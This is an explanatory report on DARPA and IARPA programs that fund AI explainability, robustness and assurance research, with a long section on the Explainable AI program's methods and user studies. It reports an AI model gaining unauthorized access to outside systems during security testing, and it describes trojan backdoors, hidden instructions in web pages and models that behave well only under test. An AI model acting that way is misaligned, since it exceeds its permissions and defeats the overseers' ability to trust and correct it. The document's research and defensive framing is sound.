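# DARPA and IARPA programs as funders of AI assurance and robustness research

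## What do DARPA and IARPA do, and what is AI assurance?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are United States government agencies that pay for high-risk research, DARPA for the military and IARPA for the intelligence services. Since about 2017, both have funded fixed-term programs meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) easier to understand, harder to attack and safer to rely on. These programs all concern AI assurance, which means confidence justified by evidence that an AI system will behave as required.

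### Two agencies that buy research

The Eisenhower administration created DARPA, the older of the two agencies, in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the administration wanted to prevent rivals from surprising the United States again. DARPA's stated mission is still to "create and prevent technological surprise", and it counts stealth technology and the internet among its results. DARPA's *AI Next* traces the agency's interest in AI to J.C.R. Licklider, a program manager in the 1960s who oversaw early research on how people and computers might think together.

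DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which has also been called the Department of War since 2025. The agency reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. His testimony to Congress, *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026), described bringing DARPA and five other technology offices under a single set of priorities.

IARPA is a deliberate copy of DARPA. Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* dates the idea to 2006 and the agency to 2007. IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Our Mission* describes its founding as part of the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the intelligence agencies wanted the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals,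 IARPA merged three existing research units, one each from the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency. It now devotes a good deal of its work to AI. On one day in April 2026, IARPA (2026) released five new AI-focused programs.

Neither agency runs large laboratories of its own. Officials called program managers design the programs and pay outside teams, known as performers, to do the research. One example is TrojAI, an IARPA program on hidden sabotage in AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four lead performers, including the chip designer ARM and the research institute SRI International, and a separate group of testers that included the National Institute of Standards and Technology and Sandia National Laboratory. IARPA does not use the results itself. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity*, the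 agency has no "operational mission" and expects the intelligence agencies to adopt what its programs produce.

DARPA publishes its budget. Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. IARPA's budget is harder to find, probably because it is part of the largely classified National Intelligence Program. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the program's total request as $81.9 billion, with no line for IARPA.

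The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts DARPA's AI research at $322.3 million in fiscal 2024, an estimated $323.9 million in 2025 and a proposed $241.8 million in 2026. The proposed figure is between 5 and 6 percent of DARPA's enacted 2026 budget, though this compares a request with an appropriation. The proposed figure is probably also an undercount, because the council files each program under its main subject, and DARPA's proposed $195.6 million for cybersecurity may well include work that depends on AI. The council's tables do not separate assurance from other AI research, and they have no row for IARPA.

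These sums are small compared with what the companies building the most capable models spend. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) cited a similar figure from the Financial Times, which had confirmed it with unnamed sources. OpenAI's $19.18 billion is nearly sixty times DARPA's estimated AI spending for fiscal 2025 and more than four times the agency's entire budget for 2026. The comparison is crude, since OpenAI's total covers everything from training runs to product engineering. Still, an agency with a few hundred million dollars a year for AI cannot match such companies at building large models, and has to pick problems where a modest sum can achieve a lot.

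### Explainability, robustness, assurance and alignment

These four words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably to mean "safe AI". A hypothetical self-driving supply truck, whose camera feeds images to a vision model, can illustrate the differences. Engineers call the vision model a learning-enabled component, meaning a part whose behavior comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

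Explainability concerns whether a person can find out why the system did what it did. Suppose the truck brakes hard on an empty road, and a software tool highlights the patch of the camera image that weighed most in the decision, which turns out to be a long shadow. The operator has learned something useful. The truck will still brake at the next shadow. (Researchers now more often talk of interpretability, which overlaps heavily with explainability but tends to mean studying the inner workings of a model.)

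Robustness is the ability to keep working correctly when inputs are unusual or when an attacker has chosen them. A robust truck recognizes a stop sign under snow, and also one covered with stickers designed to fool the camera. The second case is much harder because an attacker can study the defense and try again. For this reason, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced a program of that name, defines adversarial robustness in terms of "a thinking adversary."

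There is a standard mathematical version. Write f for a model that sorts images into categories and x for one image. The model is robust at x, up to a limit ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ whose size is at most ε.

An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ, within the limit, for which the equation fails. The equation requires only that the model's answer stay the same, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for x and every altered version within the limit satisfies it. Robustness also depends on how the size of a change is measured. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a guarantee against faint changes across the whole image may not cover it.

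Assurance is the evidence that the truck has the qualities people claim for it, rather than another of those qualities. A truck could be perfectly safe and have no assurance if nobody had checked it. When a safety board asks why it should believe that the truck will not hit pedestrians, the engineers reply with an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to test results, proofs and records of how they built the system.

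DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes an early program on vehicles that learn, explains why older assurance methods work poorly for such systems. Engineers have traditionally followed strict design standards and then tested the finished product, assuming it would not change once in service. A system that keeps learning does change, so the program aimed for what it called continual assurance, in which engineers make a provisional argument for safety at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change. For the truck, the argument might be that it can always stop in time if the camera spots a pedestrian forty meters away. An onboard monitor would then slow the truck whenever the camera's images stopped resembling the training data, because the camera might then miss a pedestrian at that distance.

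Alignment with human intent concerns whether a system pursues what people meant. If operators tell the truck's planning software to deliver its cargo as fast as possible, it may take a short cut through a school playground. The truck's perception may be working properly, and its engineers may be able to see from its log exactly why it chose that route. They may even have proved that it always picks the fastest one. A system can therefore be robust, explainable and well assured and still do something nobody wanted. Some DARPA work uses "alignment" in a more specific sense, to mean how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular trusted person when experts disagree about the right answer.

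### An outside attacker and a model with the wrong goal

What an attacker can do to a model depends on which stage of its lifecycle they can access. Someone who controls only the inputs can craft adversarial examples. If the target is a language model that reads web pages or documents, they can also hide instructions in the text that the model may follow. Someone who can query a model many times may be able to copy it or recover some of its training data.

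An attacker with access to the training process can plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In IARPA's example, a model tells soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and an attacker trains it to treat anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. The patch is rare, so the model does well in ordinary tests and fails only when the attacker wants it to. Attackers can get this access because developers often train on public datasets too large to police fully, or adapt models that strangers have published online. IARPA warns that a trojan might survive the adaptation.

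In all these cases, someone outside the model wants it to fail. Defenders can therefore write a threat model, which describes what the attacker can access, how much the attacker can change and what the attacker's goal is, and then hire people to act as the attacker.

A model can be misaligned without any attacker tampering with its training data or inputs, because the fault lies in what training taught it to pursue. Roughly, training rewards the model according to a measurable score, while its developers care about something harder to measure. The two agree in the situations that came up in training, so the model can learn to pursue the score, or some other goal that happened to go along with it. The difference shows only later, in situations where pursuing the learned goal no longer produces what the developers want. Keeping attackers out doesn't address this problem. Testing also helps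 less than one would like, because a capable model that can tell a test from real use might behave well in the test to further a goal its developers would reject.

Recent events have made it easier to imagine a model causing trouble without an intruder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the AI company Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. It is less clear whether this counts as misalignment, because the model may have taken its security task further than its developers intended, which is a milder fault than having a settled goal of its own.

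The two problems are similar in one respect. A model with a trojan behaves well until it encounters the trigger, and a deceptive model would behave well until it detected some sign that nobody was checking. Tools for finding trojans might therefore help find deceptive models. But researchers who study trojans can plant the triggers themselves, so they know the right answers when they grade a detector, whereas they have no known answers to grade against when looking for a goal that nobody planted.

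### The programs

The first assurance programs began while DARPA was expanding its AI work generally. In September 2018 its director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next at the agency's sixtieth-anniversary symposium, as AFCEA's *DARPA Pumps $2 Billion Into Next-Gen AI* reported. DARPA promised more than $2 billion over several years for some 50 new and existing programs, or about $40 million each on average. The campaign's themes included robustness, security and explainability, but also common-sense reasoning, lower power consumption and the automation of office work such as vetting people for security clearances. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker justified the public money by saying that DARPA would take on problems with too much risk or "too little financial return for industry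 in the short term".

Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy were already under way by then, and GARD followed in 2019. The table lists these and later programs roughly by start date. The start years are approximate because many months can pass between a call for proposals and the first paid work. For programs still running, the last column gives what the agency aims to produce.

| Program | Agency | Years | Question | Main product |
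|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Can a learned model explain its decisions so that users know when to trust it? | Explanation methods, studies of users, an open-source toolkit |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | From 2017 (ended) | Can engineers assure the safety of a vehicle that learns? | Public tools for design-time checks and monitoring in use |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | 2019–2024 | Can models resist inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them? | Open-source software for testing attacks and defenses |
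| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | IARPA | From 2019 (ended) | Can an inspector find a hidden backdoor in a finished model? | Detectors, test data, a public leaderboard |
| In the Moment | DARPA | From 2022 | Can an algorithm make hard medical choices as a trusted person would? | Adjustable decision algorithms and a measure of alignment |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Can AI find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help? | Open-source systems that find and patch flaws |
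| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | IARPA | From 2024 | How do language models mislead intelligence analysts, and what reduces the risk? | Methods for detecting and limiting such failures |
| Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) | DARPA | From 2024 | How could one measure whether an autonomous system is fit for ethically hard situations? | Benchmarks for ethical difficulty and readiness |
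| AI Quantified | DARPA | From 2024 | Can mathematics predict when a model's abilities will hold up? | Theory and methods of evaluation |
| Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) | DARPA | From 2025 | How do AI-enabled military systems fare under realistic attack? | A team and tools for attacking such systems in tests |
| Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) | DARPA | From 2026 | Can engineers join machine learning to logical reasoning and verify the result? | Methods and software for building such hybrids |
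| AI Forge | DARPA, with the National Science Foundation | From 2026 | How can universities, AI companies and government make advanced models understandable, controllable and hard to attack? | A forum that funds university research on a shared list of problems |

Most of these programs deal with attackers or unreliability. Two programs, In the Moment and ASIMOV, deal with human values in military and medical settings. AI Forge comes closest to addressing the worry that a capable model might have the wrong goal. One of its three research areas is AI control, where DARPA wants verifiable evidence that today's models stay within bounds and groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

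## How does a program manager run a research program?

Program managers at both DARPA and IARPA serve limited terms. DARPA's *Our Research*, a page from about 2016, reports roughly 100 program managers and 250 active programs, an average of two or three programs per manager. The programs lasted three to five years on average, and DARPA managers stay for about as long. Managers at both agencies tend to come from universities and companies and move on to similar places afterward. The turnover is deliberate, since someone who cannot make a career at the agency has little reason to make safe choices.

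DARPA's Explainable AI program is easy to follow because its manager, David Gunning, set out the whole plan before any team had a contract. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told prospective bidders how many teams he expected, roughly how much DARPA would pay them, how an evaluator would test their work, and when the program would end.

### From an idea to a set of teams

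A manager usually starts by finding out what researchers think they could do. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) describes how one DARPA manager came to back silicon-germanium, a material for computer chips. A university researcher showed him a graph with two data points. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. The manager sent the researcher a small sum, then called a contact at IBM, who turned out to be looking at the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million.

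To turn early bets like these into a program, the manager has to persuade the agency's director, usually by answering eight questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism. George Heilmeier wrote them when he ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the current wording. Bidders have to answer the questions too. Gunning's slides followed the outline of his upcoming call for proposals, but they contain an answer to each question.

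| Heilmeier's question, in short | Explainable AI's answer in 2016 |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Let people understand AI systems, trust them when they should and manage them |
| How do people do it today, and where does that fall short? | Machine-learning models are opaque, and the most accurate are often the hardest to explain |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Three ways of building explainable models, plus better interfaces and the psychology of explanation |
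| Who cares? | Analysts searching huge collections of video and text, and operators directing autonomous vehicles |
| What are the risks? | Explainable models might lose accuracy, so several teams would try different methods |
| How much will it cost? | About $800,000 to $2 million a year for each of 8 to 12 main teams |
| How long will it take? | About four years, from April 2017 to May 2021 |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | One evaluation at the end of the first phase and two in the second |

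The figures in the cost row come to between $26 million and $96 million over four years, excluding the costs of the evaluator and another team working on psychological theory.

Former managers treat the Heilmeier questions as prompts for discussion rather than a scoring sheet. In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, Steven Buchsbaum, who managed programs at DARPA, called them a "useful conversation starter". DARPA's *Spark Tank* (2025), a briefing for bidders, reduced them to one: "What is your business case?" DARPA's list has no explicit question about misuse, an omission that matters for AI, though a manager could read "What are the risks?" broadly enough to cover it. ARPA-H (2024), DARPA's counterpart for health research, added a question about how people might misperceive or misuse a program and another about equitable access.

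DARPA then issues a public call for proposals that defines the problem and leaves most of the method to the bidders. Bidders first send in a short version, and DARPA encourages some of them to write a full proposal. At most government research funders, outside experts score the proposals and the money goes to those with the highest scores. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), DARPA does not use this kind of peer review because of concern that reviewers mark down the most novel ideas. Managers can ask for outside opinions, but they don't have to follow any score.

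Program managers can therefore choose teams that make sense together, which a ranking would not necessarily produce. Gunning wanted some teams to modify deep neural networks, some to build models with more readable structures, and some to explain any model by observing it from outside. Another manager, whom Fuchs interviewed, had funded six teams on one problem because he had no idea which approach would win. He said that if he had funded only four and they had all failed, the two he left out might have been the ones that would have succeeded.

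### Phases, tests and the power to cut

Gunning divided his program into two phases. In the first, due to end in late 2018, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it chose, while a separate evaluator worked with the teams on common test problems and ways of scoring them. In the second, due to end in May 2021, the evaluator would test every team's system on the common problems twice. It would also test ordinary machine-learning models as a baseline.

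The scoring plan measured whether users liked an explanation separately from whether it helped them. Users would rate its clarity and usefulness. The evaluator would then check whether they could predict what the system would do next, whether they performed their own task better, and whether they relied on the system when they should. A fluent but wrong explanation can get high ratings from users and still do badly on the evaluator's checks.

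Gunning's briefing listed these measures but set no pass marks. Hardware programs can be more exact. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, ran a battery program whose teams had to aim for more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the going price was $800 to $1,200. At the end of a phase, or sooner, the program manager holds a "go/no-go" review, and a team that has missed its target can lose its funding. How strict this is depends partly on who runs the agency. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, tied funding to results due within fixed periods, typically six to nine months. He also required many universities to join teams led by established companies. Fuchs reported that universities' share of DARPA's funding fell by nearly half.

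The best public numbers on how managers use this power come from ARPA-E, which opened its internal records to researchers. By law, its program directors (the equivalent of program managers) must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Every quarter they rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it is behind but recoverable, or red if it has missed a major milestone. The National Academies found that 55 percent of these ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A project rated red had a 66 percent chance of another red the next quarter. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with revised targets is probably higher, since the database didn't separately record changes within a milestone.

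Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's records to see when directors changed a project's budget or timetable. Directors often made such changes, and more in response to bad results than to good ones. This suggests that active management mainly limits losses, which makes it easier to risk funding an unusual proposal.

A program also needs someone to take over its results, a step the agencies call transition. DARPA starts planning for this before a program begins. A military service may adopt the technology as a funded program, or companies may develop it and then sell it to the military. Gunning's teams were to finish by handing over software toolkits for future users, though this didn't guarantee that anyone would use them.

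### Contracts, tournaments and prizes

IARPA works much the same way but spends more heavily on measurement. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then its director, said testing and evaluation took a fourth of the budget and stressed that independent third parties did the evaluating. Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research* (2017) reported that the agency reviewed its projects every six months and had recently hired a chief of testing.

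Several IARPA teams usually compete toward the same targets. Matheny told Defense Daily that the agency looked for at least a tenfold improvement on the state of the art. The intelligence agencies that might use a result help choose the metrics, according to Trajectory Magazine. The testers can also withhold their data, because a team that tunes its method to the test learns little about how the method would do elsewhere. In TrojAI, for example, they graded backdoor detectors on models that the teams had never seen.

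When targets are hard, a useful result can still miss them. In the IARPA podcast episode *Disbelief to Doubt*, the agency's Rob Rahmer described research that falls short of its target but improves on earlier work by perhaps a factor of ten. He said the agency gladly takes the improvement, but "programmatically, we don't meet those metrics and we move on".

IARPA has recently changed how it buys some of this work. ExecutiveGov reported that IARPA's new AI programs of 2026 use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules.

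A prize competition gives the manager much less control, because the agency sets a task and pays the teams that do best, with little power to redirect a team halfway through. It can, however, attract people who would never bid for a defense contract. There may also be no particular customer for the result. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) contrasted DARPA's contest for disaster-response robots, which might eventually benefit many agencies, with RadioMap, a contract program on radio spectrum that the Marine Corps was already helping to test. DARPA later used a prize for the AI Cyber Challenge, which suited the format because entries could be scored automatically.

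### Does the model work?

Much of the case for the model is historical. In *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, Bonvillian ties the rise of American innovation after 1945 to defense research and contrasts DARPA with the "pipeline" that Vannevar Bush, the presidential science adviser, proposed that year. In the pipeline, government funds basic research and waits for products to emerge. DARPA's managers also work on the stages in between. Admirers point to the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS, cases chosen because they succeeded. Programs that led nowhere attract fewer historians, so these cases show that the model can produce very large successes but not how often it does.

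Fuchs looked more closely at what managers do. The study used about fifty interviews, conducted between 2006 and 2008, with managers, professors and people in industry connected with one DARPA office and four chip technologies. Fuchs found that managers spotted researchers working separately on similar ideas, funded several of them, and made them present their results to one another at workshops. Two leading silicon-germanium researchers who had never published or patented together met this way. DARPA's interest also persuaded IBM to invest its own money.

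The choice of cases is again a problem. Two of the four technologies had already reached mainstream production, and industry road maps listed the other two as potentially critical. Fuchs left the study of technologies that nobody adopted to later research. Some interviewees were also less enthusiastic. One computer company's representative said that most of its laboratories' DARPA work had never produced anything of commercial value.

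*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, covered 150 programs that DARPA completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO could not calculate a reliable success rate because DARPA defined and tracked transition too inconsistently. From a small random sample of ten programs, GAO concluded that the most important factors in successful transition were demand from a military or commercial user and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. It made three recommendations, on reviewing transition plans, training managers and sharing technical data, and the Defense Department carried out none of them.

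The strongest quantitative evidence is about how projects are selected. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but lets its directors overrule them, so the directors' choices can be compared with what the reviewers would have chosen. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, did this for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. If a program funded N projects, they set a cutoff at the Nth-highest average score and called any funded project below it "promoted". In the battery program, which funded 9 of 74 proposals, the cutoff was the ninth-highest score.

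Of 165 finished projects, 55 percent were promoted. If scores had not affected the decisions, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent, the overall rejection rate. So the directors gave reviewers' scores some weight, but not a great deal. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to favor those that reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

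The promoted projects did about as well as the others, judging by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. They were 4 percentage points more likely to show at least one of these, with a standard error of 7 points. That is compatible with anything from a deficit of about 10 points to an advantage of about 18, so the result rules out only a large disadvantage. The researchers could not see how the rejected proposals would have turned out, and even the oldest projects had begun only six years before the study ended. Kearney also disclosed that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding. DARPA cannot be studied in the same way because it has no peer-review scores to compare with its managers' choices.

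Other governments have copied the model, including Britain's with ARIA. But *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that governments have had trouble setting up such agencies, including one at the Department of Homeland Security. This may be partly because the model suits only some problems. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that it belongs in fields with a clear mission and a young technology that can still improve a lot, where existing funders and markets leave good ideas unused.

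### What this means for safety research

AI safety fits that description quite well. The individual problems within it fit the Heilmeier questions much less evenly.

Suppose one team proposes to detect backdoors in image classifiers and another proposes to find out whether a capable model is concealing a goal. Only the backdoor team can easily say how its method will be tested, because testers know which backdoors they planted but have no comparable record of goals that arose by accident. A manager who needs numbers by the end of a phase will tend to prefer the backdoor proposal, or to have the other team test its method only on models that researchers have trained to conceal a goal.

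The question "Who cares?" also favors research with an immediate military use. An army that wants self-driving trucks has an obvious use for a vision system that isn't fooled by stickers on road signs. It has less immediate use for a way of supervising models more capable than any it owns. The companies that train the most capable models are the natural users of that research. DARPA's rules allow results to reach civilian industry first, but the program manager then depends on firms that may have no obligation to the agency.

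AI can also change a lot in four years. Gunning planned his common tests around classifying multimedia data and steering simulated vehicles, and the schedule ended about eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A manager can rewrite the tests as the technology changes, as ARPA-E's directors often did with milestones. But some safety questions take longer than four years to study, because they concern systems that don't exist yet.

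A manager with tens of millions of dollars can create a field quickly by funding ten teams at once and making them meet, but can leave it just as quickly when the program ends. DARPA warns in its archive that its former managers and their support teams may no longer be available to answer questions about their work. A university group that has hired students for the program has to find other money, and any software needs a new maintainer.

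Defenders of the deadline can reply that an agency that renewed every program would soon have no money for new ones, and that a new manager is free to return to an old problem with better tools. Some evidence supports this. At ARPA-E, 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this made them more likely to fail. But those handovers happened while the projects were still funded, which is easier than reviving work years later. According to the same assessment, DARPA's offices have also pursued some challenges for decades through a series of programs.

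The gaps between AI assurance programs on the same problem have varied. SABER, which also concerns attacks on AI, began a year after GARD ended. AI Forge, which has a shared governing council and also concerns understanding models, began five years after Explainable AI ended.

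## Did the Explainable AI program help people understand AI?

DARPA designed its Explainable AI program (XAI) for people who act on an AI system's output. An intelligence analyst, for example, might get a list of suspicious videos from a classifier and have to decide which ones belong in a report. DARPA wanted such people to know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. By 2021 the program's researchers had plenty of evidence that this is hard and some evidence about what helps, but they had no ranking of the methods they had built.

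### The plan and the teams

The program's founders began planning in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before calling for proposals. They assumed that more accurate techniques are harder to explain, with deep neural networks the most accurate and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, the easiest to explain. Gunning showed bidders a chart that placed more than a dozen techniques by accuracy and explainability. The chart was "notional", meaning it illustrated the idea and did not plot measurements.

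Work started in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the eleven worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems such as simulated drones, and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. One of the eleven, the software company Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, the top of the range Gunning had announced.

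### Three ways to explain a model

Some teams built models that people can read directly. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with a family of models that includes decision trees. A tree for the supply truck described earlier might check whether an object is within forty meters and then whether it is in the truck's lane, and the results would determine whether the truck brakes. People can explain a decision by following the branch that led to it. This explanation can't misdescribe the calculation because it is the calculation. But the tree needs meaningful inputs, such as an object's distance and lane, and a camera supplies only pixels. A tree with ten thousand branches would also be too large for people to read.

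Other teams took explanations from inside deep networks. The most common kind is the saliency map, which colors each part of an image by how much it matters to the model's answer. Let f(x) be the model's score for "truck" and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. A simple saliency map shows, for every pixel,

|∂f/∂xᵢ|,

or how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the explanation is just the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 5 and 0.1, the first input matters fifty times as much as the second. In a deep network these sensitivities differ from one image to the next, so each map explains only one decision.

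A saliency map indicates where in the image the evidence lies, but not what the network takes it to be. Network dissection, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), goes further by giving names to individual neurons. Researchers start with a large set of images in which people have outlined wheels, trees, windows and so on. They run the images through the network and record where each neuron responds strongly. For every pairing of a neuron with a concept, they then compute

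overlap = (area where the neuron responds and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of these is true).

A neuron gets the label "wheel" if its overlap is highest for wheels and passes a threshold. The defense contractor Raytheon BBN, whose team included MIT researchers, turned such labels into sentences. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". But a label records only a correlation, so the network may not have used its wheel neuron to recognize this bicycle. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things.

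The remaining teams treated the model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to imitate it. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, predates the program. It makes many altered copies z of an input, for instance by graying out parts of an image, and records the model's output f(z) for each. It then looks for a simple model g that makes this sum small:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image. The weights inside g then show which parts of the image raised the score. Texas A&M University trained small, readable models to mimic deep ones. Charles River systematically added and removed concepts that a person would recognize, and built a causal model of how each one affected the system's output. A model that imitates another can closely match its outputs but compute them differently.

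### Thousands of users and no common exam

The program dropped Gunning's plan for common test problems because its leaders decided they would learn more from a wide variety. Instead, the Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators, led by Eric Vorm, built a system for scoring the teams' user studies on such things as the choice of task, the participants and the analysis. This probably made the studies better, but nobody could say whether one team's explanations worked better than another's, since the teams had tested them on different people doing different tasks.

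The psychologists had to scale back too. DARPA had asked them for a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work, but the program's leaders later conceded that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model of how an explanation might change a user's understanding, and then their performance and trust. The evaluators used it to decide what to measure.

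The program's user studies had 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Matt Turek, who took over as program manager in 2019. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked alone through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where it is harder to know how carefully people read the explanations.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved their work only in some circumstances. Turek reported that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, that they were most useful when the AI was wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them could hurt performance. One of the more promising results came from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, whose system explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists well-chosen examples.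 The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they diagnosed the condition, which suggests they had learned something about the algorithm.

### Oregon State's search for an explanation that works

Experiments at Oregon State University show in more detail what can go wrong. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes one with 124 participants who had never taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, they watched an AI agent play a simple game in which it controlled a tank and chose what to attack. They predicted each of 14 decisions, then saw what the agent did, along with whatever explanation their group received.

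One group got saliency maps and another got "reward bars". The agent chose the action a with the highest estimated value Q(s, a) in the current state of the game s, and the researchers had built it so that this value was a sum of six parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

The bars showed each part of the agent's expected score separately, such as the points for destroying enemy forts and the penalty for damaging friendly ones. This let a person compare the expected gains and penalties of two targets. A third group got both kinds of explanation and a fourth got neither.

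At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Full marks required four basic facts, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a large gap, about 23 points out of 100, which would remain significant after correcting for the six possible comparisons between groups.

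The participants' predictions were less encouraging. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. No group improved with practice, and people who saw the reward bars found the work more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

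The agent also had an unplanned fault. During training, it sometimes made random moves that hit its own side, and it kept predicting penalties for this after the random moves had stopped. Eight of the 124 participants showed that they understood this, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Most participants who saw the bars missed the fault, even though the bars exposed it.

*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the team's next step. The team suspected that the agent was hard to explain because it had no model of what would happen after its move, so they built a new agent for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. It looked ahead through possible moves and countermoves, as a chess program does, and they showed users part of its search. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the look-ahead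 made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the other 11 made 20. The study was small, and a comment that draws on an explanation may still be mistaken.

The team also noticed that participants had to work out for themselves how to use an explanation. The US Army had faced a similar problem in training soldiers, and in the 1970s it devised the after-action review, a structured discussion of an exercise. Oregon State adapted this into seven steps. A facilitator explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the participants consider what should happen, record what happened, explain why and write down a lesson. Finally, they draw lessons from the decisions as a whole.

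Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but not AI (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). Everyone saw the same agent and the same explanations, which contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a kind when the opponent could have built only one. The bugs came from the agent's real mistakes, though the researchers had exaggerated some that were too small to notice.

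| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Average share of reports that were real bugs | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues describe people who used the review as almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. The average share of bugs found rose about threefold. The review also made people finish one part of the explanation before moving to the next, so some of the gain may come from making them look harder, though one could argue that a review is meant to do that. People who used the review still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs in an agent that they knew was going to lose.

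### The critics

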